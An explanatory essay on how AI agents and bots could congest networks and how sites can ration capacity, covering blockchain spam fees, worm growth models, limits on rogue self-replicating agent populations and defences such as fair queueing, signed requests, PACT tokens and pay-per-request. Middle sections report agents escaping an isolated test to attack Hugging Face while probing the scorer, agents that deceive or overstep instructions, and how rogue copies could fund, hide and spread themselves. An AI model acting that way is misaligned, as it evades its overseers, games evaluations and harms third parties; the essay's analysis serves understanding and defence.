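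Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February. Wang and colleagues report that spam's share of the computing work fell from 27% to around 10% and mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. After each of the first two steps, spam fell by roughly half while other use grew.

The next two increases didn't work as well. Spam doubled after one and rose by 48% after the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more opportunities for profit. This fits the lottery, because a bigger prize can cancel out a higher fee. Overall, spam was only 28% lower in February than in October.

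The evidence from Arbitrum is weaker. Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, and there was 23% less spam in the next three months than in the three before, whereas in the lottery, doubling the cost of a request would halve the number of requests. Other use of Arbitrum fell by 16% over the same period, so the fee probably did not cause all of the drop in spam.

So fees reduced the waste but didn't end it. Solana's bots also remained active after the reforms of 2022, and in 2025 Flashbots reported that trading bots were using 40% of the space in Solana's blocks. People could still use the network, however. In Wang and colleagues' model, spam's share levels off as a blockchain grows, so it doesn't eventually crowd out everyone else.

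### From trading bots to AI agents

These bots were simple programs, and winning the lottery did not depend on intelligence. A language model instructed to win a limited item competes for the same kind of prize at the same cost per request, and it can use a script to send duplicates as fast as any trading bot. An agent that consulted its model before every request would compete poorly, because running the model would cost far more than sending the request.

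AI agents could make such races more common by letting people without programming skills enter them. In the table, going from ten owners to 100 adds only 10% to the requests, which suggests that agents would matter less for races that already have many entrants. The effect would be larger for small prizes that nobody bothers to race for today, such as a restaurant reservation, a doctor's appointment or a discounted flight.

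Most tasks that people give agents don't involve competing with others. Someone who wants an ordinary washing machine gains nothing by ordering it 1,000 times, and would have to cancel or return the extra machines if the orders went through. A shop can also ignore duplicate orders from the same account, although duplicates are harder to spot if a bot can open thousands of accounts.

The damage would also usually spread less far than it did on Solana. Every validator there had to handle the same flood, so one sale stopped the whole network. A flood at a ticket seller's website mainly affects that seller's customers and any other sites that share its servers.

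Agents could also settle some of these conflicts by paying one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, give the example of two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The agent whose user cares less about the booking gives way in return for a payment in a special currency for agents, which it can spend on something its user wants more. The agents then exchange a few offers instead of racing to the booking page.

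Some evidence suggests that language models can make such deals. In simulations in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating exchanged resources and negotiated over access without explicit economic instructions. Doing the same with millions of strangers online would be much harder, because an agent would need to know that the other side will keep its promise.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate ever faster to get their users better deals, much as trading firms competed on speed in the stock market. Each owner might gain by having its agent make more offers than the others, and the service hosting the negotiations would have to process every offer. The paper also cites early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better terms, so people with cheaper agents could repeatedly get worse deals.

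The main worry is a financial failure like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar failure among AI agents could spread to the wider economy even while every network involved was working normally.

### Stolen computing power

Someone who steals the access key to another person's account with a model vendor can run copies of an agent at the victim's expense or sell the access to others. The price then no longer limits use, but the account's quota still does. The vendor's service usually keeps working, and the victim discovers a large bill or a used-up allowance.

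Other criminals break into computers and use them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that some blockchains reward with new coins. Two mining programs on the same machine have to share its processor, so malware authors often design their programs to find and shut down rival miners. Some also fix the security hole they used, to keep other attackers from getting in the same way.

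This is probably the closest existing parallel to the copies in *Agentic Mess* that fight over hardware, and it has gone on for years without causing the collapse in the story. The fight takes place inside the machine, and mining sends very little data over the internet. If the machine is a web server, the site may be slow for visitors. But a miner's operator earns nothing from a computer that has crashed or that its owner has switched off to investigate, so the operator has some reason to leave the machine usable.

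## Agents that copy themselves

Criminals usually install mining programs on computers, whereas a worm copies itself from each computer it infects to others. Worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and they are the best evidence of how quickly self-copying programs can multiply, what stops them and how they affect other people's service.

### How a worm grows

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, model a worm with an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Suppose N computers have the flaw that the worm exploits, and let i be the fraction of them that it has infected so far. Then

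di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected fraction grows. The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer reaches per second, and 1 − i is the chance that a computer it reaches is still uninfected. At first i is tiny, nearly every hit is a new infection, and the number of infected computers doubles every 0.69/β seconds. Once the worm has half of the vulnerable computers, half of its hits are wasted. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

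i(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

Here T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable computers.

If each copy tries r addresses per second, chosen at random from about 4.3 billion, then β = rN/4.3 billion. A flaw that is twice as common therefore lets a worm reach twice as many computers and spread twice as fast.

The equation assumes that nobody removes the worm and that its copies interfere with each other only by targeting the same computers. The second assumption was false for two famous worms, whose copies also competed for processors and bandwidth.

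In November 1988, the Morris worm spread through an internet of about 60,000 computers. It kept copying itself inside the computers it had entered, and the copies slowed those machines by using up their processing time. Restarting a computer helped only briefly, because new copies overloaded it again within minutes. The worm destroyed no files, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

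The figure of 6,000 infected computers given in press reports is doubtful. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a rate that somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users elsewhere estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the fix. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

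The Slammer worm of January 2003 was much faster. It infected at least 75,000 computers running Microsoft's database software. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and didn't wait for replies, so each copy sent packets as fast as its connection allowed, which was about 4,000 per second early on. With N = 75,000, the equation gives β = 0.07 and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured 8.5 seconds, which is close given that 75,000 is a minimum.

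At its measured early pace, the Slammer worm would have spread from one computer to 90% of the vulnerable ones in under three minutes. It took up to ten minutes because, after about three, it had filled large parts of the network and its copies were competing for bandwidth. If all 75,000 copies had kept up the early rate, they would have sent 300 million packets per second, but the actual peak was about 55 million.

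*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm caused airlines to cancel flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines to fail, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, to lose its data-entry terminals. Most of the disruption happened inside organisations with infected computers, because packets from those computers filled the organisation's internet connection or crashed its network equipment. Most long-distance networks appeared to remain stable, although there were several reports of trouble.

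Slammer's traffic would be unremarkable today. The worm sent 55 million packets per second, each 404 bytes long, for a total of 0.18 Tbps. That is less than half the capacity of a single 400-gigabit port and about as much traffic as 90,000 of the example agents would generate. Long-distance links have far more capacity than they did in 2003, but a small organisation's connection can still fill up.

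### How an AI agent differs from a worm

The Slammer worm could run on any computer with the flaw it exploited. A copy of an AI agent also needs a model, and the weights of a large open model such as Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, more than a billion times Slammer's size. Sending them takes 11 hours over a 100 Mbps line. A 10-gigabit data-centre link takes seven minutes, but the receiving machine still needs several expensive chips to run the model. A capable agent therefore can't run on home routers and web cameras as botnet software does, and N is the number of copies it can find hardware for.

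In other ways an agent has the advantage over a worm. A worm's author chooses its methods in advance, and the worm dies out when owners repair the flaws it depends on. An agent could change its methods, so N can grow again after a repair. It could also earn money and rent chips openly.

Agents that pay their own running costs can keep copying themselves until those costs equal their combined income. If all the copies together can earn R dollars an hour and each costs c dollars an hour to run, at most R/c of them can keep running.

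Meanwhile, hosting companies and police would be shutting copies down. Let i now be the population as a fraction of its ceiling, and suppose that defenders remove a fraction γ of the copies each week. The equation becomes

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

and growth stops when 1 − i = γ/β. If each copy can start another every five weeks, β is 0.2 per week. Defenders who remove 10% of the copies each week then hold the population at half its ceiling, and those who remove 20% eventually eliminate it.

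Moore and colleagues point out that worms spread too fast for thresholds like this to be of much use. In 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, but it took 16 days for most owners to repair the flaw. People might have time to respond to agents that need weeks to double their numbers, if they noticed them.

### How large a population could become

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the limits on the growth of rogue agents in a 2024 analysis that Longterm Wiki reproduces. It had expected these agents to have trouble earning enough money, and trouble getting AI chips without a legitimate business, but came to think that neither was a decisive barrier. For example, agents that captured 5% of the market for one type of email fraud against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought rogue agents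 could reach thousands or millions of "human-equivalents", which is not the same as a number of copies.

The formula R/c implies that an income of $300 million a year, all spent on chips at 8 to 96 cents an hour per copy, would keep roughly 36,000 to 430,000 copies running. But the 5% share is an assumption, and the criminals who earn that money now can use AI too.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional offshoot of the *AI 2027* scenario about rapid AI progress, describes the spread of self-copying agents month by month. In mid-2026, somebody publishes a model that can copy itself onto rented computers. Some users deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately release it with money to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. Around 70% of them work only to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, mostly with resources from states, 7% have miscellaneous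 goals, and 3% are destructive. By early 2027, there are about a million copies.

In a reply to a reader, the author put the maximum at a few million copies, because the model that most of them use by then is so large. The table uses five million and assumes that every copy loads pages as the example agent does.

| Copies | Racks of 72 chips | Chip rent per year | Traffic | Share of international link capacity |
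|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 to 330 | $70 million to $840 million | 0.2 Tbps | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 280 to 3,300 | $0.7 billion to $8.4 billion | 2 Tbps | 0.1% |
| 5 million | 1,400 to 17,000 | $3.5 billion to $42 billion | 10 Tbps | 0.4% |

None of these populations would strain the long-distance links. Even five million copies would load data at only about a third of the rate of the largest known botnet flood. Their income would limit them long before the network did. Small websites would be at greater risk. A million copies would request 100,000 pages per second, enough to overload 2,000 of the example shops if they sent all their requests to those shops.

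November 2026 has passed without public evidence that anything like 100,000 rogue copies exist. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, mentions in its newsletter that researchers claimed to have talked to a fleet of rogue Chinese agents after noticing unusual activity during a hackathon, but it doesn't say how many agents there were. In mid-2026, METR (2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

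A model's ability to replicate is separate from its tendency to do so. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on individual parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The models could do many of these parts, but the institute did not consider them a credible threat to replicate on their own. That judgment is out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

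It is also unclear what counts as one of the 100,000. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* includes agents that send their earnings to the person who released them, as long as nobody controls what they do. Some criminals now work in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety reports that news broke in October 2026 of a criminal whose agents had autonomously hacked more than 100 companies. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether anyone still controlled such agents, and copies that avoided detection wouldn't appear in any count. The scenario's figure is probably far too high for 2026, but nobody can show that there are no such agents.

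### Competition from better-funded users

Rogue agents would also have to compete for chips with companies, governments and criminal groups, which have more money, cheaper hosting and often better models. This would affect even perfectly competent agents, because their income depends on how they compare with everyone else. A language model from 2020 could have made its owner rich in 2011, when nothing similar existed, but a business that relied on it today would lose its customers to competitors with newer models. In the formula, competition lowers R, and demand for chips raises c.

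Capable models will likely become much cheaper to run, but rogue agents would still be at a disadvantage because their rivals' costs would fall too. Lower costs could still let rogue agents afford more copies. If running a copy becomes ten times cheaper and the agents' total income falls by half, the maximum population is five times as large. The economic objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would capture much of the economy, but a weaker reason to expect few of them, and the load on the network depends on their number.

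The objection is also weaker for agents that steal computing power, which costs them very little until the owner notices. And they don't have to run a model on every machine they use. A few copies on good hardware could direct ordinary malware on millions of small devices, so a shortage of AI chips wouldn't limit the size of the botnet.

### Reasons to leave the network working

Self-replicating agents would need the internet to earn money and rent hardware, so they would harm themselves if they crippled it. This is more likely to restrain them if the copies share a goal. Suppose one of 1,000 copies can earn $1 by sending a burst of requests that slows the network and costs the copies $100 in total. If they share a goal, the burst is a net loss of $99, but if they are rivals, the sender bears only its own ten-cent share of the damage and gains 90 cents overall.

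But even a copy with many rivals has a selfish reason to limit its traffic, because heavy traffic attracts attention. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, it would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and many infected computers might never have been found. A rogue agent that floods a website or fills its host's connection risks being shut down, and it can't shift that risk to its rivals.

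*Agentic Mess* ends with the copies that escape detection bringing down most online services. The problem with this ending is that copies that survive because they are hard to notice are each unlikely to send enough traffic to do that. Enough of them could still do it together, but the available hardware and income make it difficult to run that many.

Agents that want to cause disruption have no reason to limit the traffic they send. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 3% of the first 100,000 copies, or 3,000, have destructive goals. If each ran scripts on ten servers with one-gigabit connections, together they could send 30 Tbps, nearly as much as the record flood that Cloudflare stopped. Most websites couldn't withstand even a small part of that without protection. The agents would first have to rent or steal 30,000 servers without anyone intervening.

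### The Hugging Face incident and the botnet warning

The best-documented case of a large group of agents escaping their limits is the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model called IM1 in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

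The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, IBTimes UK reports. They also exposed some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data, the product's functions or the service's availability.

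A group of this size doesn't generate much traffic. If the agents had exchanged all 70,000 messages and files in a single day, they would have averaged less than one per second. If all 1,200 had loaded Hugging Face's pages at the example agent's rate, they would have made 120 requests per second, enough to overload the example shop but probably not a large hosting platform.

OpenAI had started these agents for a test. They had not replicated themselves, so the incident provides little evidence about how well agents can obtain hardware. But it shows that hundreds of copies can pursue a common aim that nobody gave them. This makes it somewhat more plausible that a rogue population would act as one group, with a shared interest in keeping the network usable. Acting as one group would also make a deliberate attack by that population more dangerous.

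Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more worried about the second possibility. In an essay published on 12 September, he acknowledged that the economic damage in July had been minimal, but warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He argued that the industry should slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings about AI as hype.

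Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts doubted such a takeover was feasible. IBTimes UK attributes their doubts to the internet's fragmented structure and the resources the botnet would need. The period Amodei gave runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

A botnet's devices don't need to run the model, so the supply of AI chips is not a strong argument against his warning. The number of devices that agents could break into and how fast the owners repair them matter more. At 10 Mbps per device, matching the capacity of the international links would take about 226 million devices, roughly 75 times as many as Aisuru, Kimwolf and the two other botnets had combined.

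A botnet could do great harm without reaching that size, and whoever controlled a persistent one would have reason to keep the network it relied on running. Much of the damage in Amodei's estimate would therefore probably come from theft, extortion, sabotage and the cost of repairs. If the agents also used the botnet to flood selected services with traffic, those services could fail while the rest of the internet worked normally.

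### "Black October"

So many serious software flaws and attacks came to light in October 2026 that some security experts called the month "Black October". The Center for AI Safety describes the most disruptive case, which involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language can be identified. On 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update for two flaws that several researchers had learned to exploit with the help of AI.

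The fixes came out the next day. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install them immediately or take their sites offline until they could. Many owners, including some governments, took their sites offline as a precaution.

Visitors could not use those sites, but excess traffic was not the reason. Matthew Prince said Cloudflare had detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but Cloudflare's network handles tens of millions of requests every second, so a few million attempts spread over several days would add very little to its traffic.

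An intruder may need only a few requests to get into a vulnerable site, whereas overloading even the example shop takes more than 50 page requests per second throughout the outage. Extra servers help with heavy traffic but don't keep out an intruder, and repairing a flaw in PHP doesn't help a site that has too many visitors.

Intrusion can lead to congestion, because break-ins supply the devices for botnets, and Slammer filled networks only after it had infected computers. But intrusion can also reduce availability with almost no traffic. In 1988 and 2026, owners disconnected their systems because they feared intrusion. A small population of rogue agents known to exploit a common flaw could have the same effect.

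## Ways to divide scarce capacity among agents

Taking a website offline blocks the people who need it as well as the bots. If the only problem is too much traffic, the site's owner has milder options, such as rejecting some requests, giving each sender a share of capacity or charging for access. These methods determine who waits and who goes without, but they don't add capacity. Most of them work badly when one person running agents can pose as many people.

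### Rejecting requests early

A server that receives more requests than it can handle can refuse some immediately, a practice called load shedding. This keeps the queue short, which helps prevent metastable failures.

Refusing a request still takes some work. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second, and refusing one takes a twentieth as much work as answering it. If T requests arrive per second and the server answers a of them, its total work is a + (T − a)/20, which can't exceed 1,000.

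| Requests arriving per second | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 895 | 2,105 |
| 10,000 | 526 | 9,474 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The server still does about half its normal useful work when requests arrive at ten times its capacity. But if it did half the work on each excess request before refusing it, it would answer nothing once 2,000 requests arrived per second. Load shedding therefore works best when a delivery network refuses excess requests on its own machines, before they reach the site.

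An overloaded server has to choose which requests to refuse. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) considers a service that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 200. Without other information, the service can only drop half the requests at random, which works but may be unfair.

Refusing requests at random works better for single pages than for tasks that take many requests. If buying a washing machine takes five requests and each has a 50% chance of refusal, about 3% of buyers get through without retrying. If the shop instead turns away half the buyers at the front page and serves the rest normally, 50% get through. Ticket sellers use online waiting rooms for this reason. But a buyer who sends 100 agents to the waiting room gets 100 places, unless the seller can tell that the agents belong to the same buyer.

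### Rate limits

Under a rate limit, a server refuses requests from a sender that has made too many, even if the server has spare capacity. Many services use a method called a token bucket, in which the tokens are a counter, unrelated to the pieces of text that models read.

Suppose each visitor has a bucket that holds ten tokens and gains two per second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A visitor with a full bucket can make ten requests at once and then two per second, so at most 10 + 2t requests get through in t seconds, or 130 in a minute. An agent that sends 20 requests per second empties its bucket in just over half a second. The server then refuses nine in ten of its requests.

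The right settings are hard to find. A browser that makes 50 requests to display a page would run out of tokens before the page was complete, while an agent that needs only the HTML uses one. A limit that counts every request equally can therefore stop people before it stops agents. The owner can fix this by deducting tokens according to the work each request involves. If loading a picture uses no tokens and a search uses five, a visitor can make two searches at once and then one every two and a half seconds.

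The larger problem is deciding which requests should count toward the same limit. Most sites group them by IP address, but many people may share one address through an office network or a virtual private network (VPN), which passes its customers' traffic through its own machines. Cloudflare describes a rough correction, in which an ordinary address may send ten requests per second and a shared one 100. With that limit, 1,000 people sharing an address would each get one request every ten seconds, while a scraper using it alone would get all 100 per second. A limit per address also doesn't stop crawlers that spread their requests over thousands of addresses, as SourceHut found.

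### A separate queue for each sender

A rate limit wastes capacity if it refuses requests that the server had time to answer. Fair queueing avoids this by dividing whatever capacity is available. John Nagle proposed the basic method in RFC 970, *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985), for the switches that pass packets across a network. With a single queue, a computer that sends more packets gets more of the link. Nagle gave each sending computer its own queue and had the switch take one packet from each queue in turn, skipping empty ones.

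Suppose a server can answer 100 requests per second. Nine senders each make five requests per second, and a tenth makes 500. If the server picks at random from all the requests, it answers about 18% of them. The tenth sender gets 92 answers per second, and each of the others gets fewer than one. If the tenth sender doubles its requests to 1,000 per second, it gets 96 answers per second.

With separate queues, each of the nine light senders gets all five of its answers, which uses 45 of the 100 available. The tenth sender gets the remaining 55. Doubling its requests doesn't get it any more answers, because the extra requests only lengthen its own queue.

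Taking one item from each queue in turn is fair only if the items need equal work. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) adapted the method to packets of different lengths. A website would similarly have to count processing time rather than requests, or an agent that makes only difficult searches would get more than its share.

In *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), Scott Shenker studies what happens when self-interested users adjust their demand to the way a switch serves them. He proves that no way of ordering the queue can guarantee the most efficient result. But a method called Fair Share guarantees that selfish choices lead to a single, fair equilibrium that users can easily find, whereas serving a common queue in order of arrival guarantees none of these properties.

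Fair Share gives the highest priority to each user's traffic up to the rate of the lightest user, and lower priority to anything above it. Suppose nine users each send 50 requests per second to a server that can answer 1,000, and a tenth sends 500. In a common queue, requests would take 20 milliseconds on average, according to the queueing formula. Under Fair Share, the nine light users' requests would take an average of 2 milliseconds, as if the tenth user also sent only 50 per second, and the tenth user's would take about 36. Even if the tenth user sent 2,000 per second, the other users' requests would still take 2 milliseconds.

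Under this method, the extra delay falls on the user who causes it, which removes the incentive for overuse in the bandwidth-sharing game. However, the switch has to be able to identify which requests come from the same user.

### When copies are cheap

Suppose ten users share a service that can answer 100 requests per second, and each runs one agent. If the service divides its capacity equally among agents, each user gets ten requests per second, but a user who starts more agents gets more.

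| Agents run by one user | That user's requests per second | Requests for each other user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 11 | 55 | 5 |
| 91 | 91 | 1 |

If all ten users respond by running 91 agents each, every user is back to ten requests per second but pays for 91 agents, and the service has 910 queues to manage.

The computer scientist John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant in a large network can almost always pose as many. Fair queueing and rate limits therefore need a way to detect that 91 agents have one owner, or at least to tie each share to something the owner can't easily multiply.

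### Signed requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on identifying bots. The IETF's *WG Action* announcement lists the need to manage servers' resources and prevent impersonation among the reasons for the group. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how the group's method, Web Bot Auth, works.

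A bot's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The bot signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then apply a rate limit to the web address instead of the IP address, so one limit covers all the machines the operator uses. The signature is very hard to forge, unlike a user-agent string.

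A valid signature does not show that the operator is honest or that the bot is harmless. An operator can also abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this; their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. A site could give newcomers only a small allowance until they have behaved well for a while, but this would hinder new companies as well as offenders.

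A site must also decide what one share should represent. If a vendor signs all its agents' requests with keys from one address, an equal share per address gives a vendor with a million users the same capacity as a hobbyist with one. To give the vendor a larger share, the site has to guess how many of those users want its pages. Signed identities are therefore useful for stopping a badly written crawler but are little help in dividing capacity among people.

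Signing can also create a new way for many agents to fail at once. If the server that publishes an operator's keys goes down, websites that need to fetch those keys can't verify the operator's requests. A site that treats unverified requests as attacks could then lock out the operator's customers. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep using stored keys after a failed fetch.

Cloudflare lists itself, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services among the companies that already sign requests from their platforms. The specification for these signatures was still a working draft on 1 September 2026.

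Some of the strongest objections to reliable bot identification concern how sites could use it. A shop could block the bots that compare its prices, and an employer could block those that check its job advertisements for discrimination. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives these examples and proposes that bots prove membership of an approved group instead of identifying themselves. An organisation would vet each bot, perhaps by checking that its owner is a registered company or has paid $100. The website would learn which organisation had vetted the bot, but not which bot it was.

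A site could still limit each bot separately, because the cryptography shows when a bot tries to claim a second allowance within a set period. But the site could no longer ban a particular bot by name or keep a record of what each one did. Rescorla and Barnes describe this tradeoff as deliberate, and warn that the design has not yet had much security analysis.

### Certifying users without naming them

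On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare, Shopify, and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a related proposal that covers people as well as bots. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) observes that a website can control excessive use without a visitor's name. It only needs to check that the visitor is within a rate limit and that the limit is tied to something scarce.

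The process has three steps:

1. A website where the user has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, gives the user's browser anonymous endorsements. Mozilla calls this website an Anchor.
2. When the user visits another site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. The party that issues the credential, called a Moderator, may be the site itself or a service that several sites share. It learns that an Anchor it trusts issued the endorsement, but not which one.
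3. The credential contains a hidden counter. The Moderator can raise or lower the counter as the user browses, without seeing its value or linking one visit to another.

An agent can carry its user's credentials. If a user with 91 agents has only one credential, all 91 use the same counter and together get no more than anyone else's single agent. Equal shares depend on this limit, which fails if the user can easily obtain 91 credentials.

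The privacy protection makes that failure more likely. Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give every visitor the same starting allowance. Mozilla acknowledges that this means setting the allowance to suit the weakest Anchor. Suppose a Moderator accepts both $5 subscriptions and email accounts that cost ten cents. Someone who wants 91 credentials then pays $9.10 instead of $455. The Moderator can stop accepting email accounts, but this shuts out people who have nothing else to offer. In Rescorla and Barnes's version, a site can set different allowances for different Anchors, but it learns which Anchor each bot used.

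Mozilla's design allows an agent's operator to act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, so Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* overstates its objection that PACT does nothing about agents that act without a person. Websites would still have to decide whether to trust an operator that vouches for its own agents.

PACT was still only a proposal in July 2026. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a technical draft that grew out of it, is an individual submission without the backing of a working group. The IETF created a mailing list to discuss the idea. PACT probably won't be able to protect an overloaded website for some time.

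Critics have focused on what would happen if PACT succeeded. *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026) accepts most of the cryptography but argues that an optional token could become compulsory without anyone deciding to require it. At first, a token would only let its holder skip a puzzle. As more visitors carried tokens, sites would have reason to be more suspicious of visitors without them, until those visitors could hardly use the web. Archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers would suffer most.

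The same critique predicts a market in tokens, because people could sell theirs to bot operators. Issuers might respond by tying tokens to approved devices, which would restore a kind of control that browser developers had already rejected. In 2023, after similar objections, Google abandoned a proposal to let websites check a visitor's device and software. Apple has used a narrower, more private system since 2022, but it relies on hardware that the manufacturer controls.

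Mozilla replies that sites would choose their own Moderators, Moderators would choose their own Anchors, and people without endorsements could still solve a puzzle or create an account. That protects these people from a sudden ban but not from the gradual change critics fear, because nothing obliges sites to keep the alternatives usable. Cloudflare concedes that a system for proving one thing about a visitor can later require proof of something else. It answers that sites already demand accounts and block shared addresses, and will do so more often without an anonymous method. This is a good reason to prefer PACT to compulsory accounts, but it doesn't settle who would stop the system from becoming a barrier.

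PACT would also leave existing ways of tracking people in place. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, promised less friction "without sacrificing privacy", according to Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse*. A Register article reposted by SoylentNews called this an overstatement, because websites could still recognise a browser by its technical details.

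### Making visitors compute

A website can make each visitor do some computational work, so that it doesn't need to identify them. Anubis, the filter that GNOME uses, works this way. The developer Xe Iaso wrote it in 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's personal code server.

Anubis sends the browser a piece of text. The browser adds a number, puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random, and checks whether the string starts with enough zeros. If not, it tries another number. If the string must start with four zeros in base 16, each try has a one in 65,536 chance of success. The server checks the answer with a single calculation, then gives the browser a pass that normally lasts a week.

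Suppose a processor core in a data centre makes two million tries per second and an old phone makes 50,000.

| Zeros required | Average tries | Data-centre core | Old phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 8 seconds | 5.6 minutes |

If the processor core rents for five cents an hour, even the harder puzzle costs a bot's owner only about a hundredth of a cent, while the phone's owner will probably have left before it is solved. No difficulty setting is both easy enough for that phone and expensive enough to deter a well-funded crawler. The puzzle deters AI agents even less, because a copy of an agent that costs at least eight cents an hour to run already costs more than the core.

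The filter nevertheless stopped nearly all the requests that GNOME counted, probably because many crawlers don't run the scripts on a page and so never attempted the puzzle. This protection lasts only until the crawlers' developers adapt. In August 2025, Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts code, reported that AI crawlers could now solve Anubis's puzzles.

An agent that controls an ordinary browser passes the check without any adaptation. A crawler can also make many requests with one pass, so the site still needs to limit how much each pass allows.

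### Charging for requests

Charging for each request makes agents' owners drop the requests they value least. Suppose the example shop receives 200 requests per second, four times its capacity. If 150 of them are worth less than a tenth of a cent to the owners, a charge of that amount brings demand down to what the shop can handle. The shop doesn't need to know who sent each request, but it needs to find the right price, which changes with demand.

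The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in *Charging and Rate Control for Elastic Traffic* (1997) that each user decide how much to pay and receive a share of the capacity in proportion to that payment. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second, and three users pay $5, $3 and $2 an hour. They get 50, 30 and 20 requests per second, and the price is ten cents an hour for each request per second. If more users join, each existing user's share shrinks and the price rises automatically.

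When payment determines each user's share, starting more copies of an agent doesn't increase it. If the user who pays $5 divides that money among 91 agents, together they still get 50 requests per second. This avoids the problem with equal shares, because copying an agent doesn't copy its owner's money.

Kelly showed that this method produces the greatest total value if each user is too small to affect the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) studied users who know that their own payments affect the price, and proved that at most a quarter of the possible value is lost. Both results measure value by what users are willing to pay, so a company may outbid a student whose need is more urgent. The fee increases on the Base blockchain also showed that bots can pay more and keep sending transactions when they stand to gain more.

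In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets a site's owner set a price for each crawler request. A crawler that asks for a page receives a "payment required" message with the price, and can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

How much crawlers pay is unclear. Weiss and colleagues reviewed Cloudflare's first year of stricter crawler controls but did not report the number of paid requests or the revenue from them. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but describe most as individually negotiated and unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. These agreements pay for the right to use content. If an AI company pays a fixed sum per year, additional requests cost it nothing, so the agreement does little to prevent congestion.

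Google's crawler is the largest and the hardest for publishers to charge, because Google uses it for both search and AI. A publisher that insists on payment risks disappearing from Google's search results, and by Cloudflare's count, Google supplies about 88% of the visitors that websites receive through referrals.

Agents that buy things as they go need a quicker way to pay. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 for payments between programs. A server replies to a request with a price, and the agent's software signs a payment in digital currency and sends the request again. In principle, an agent could pay a tenth of a cent for a page this way, if processing the payment costs much less than that.

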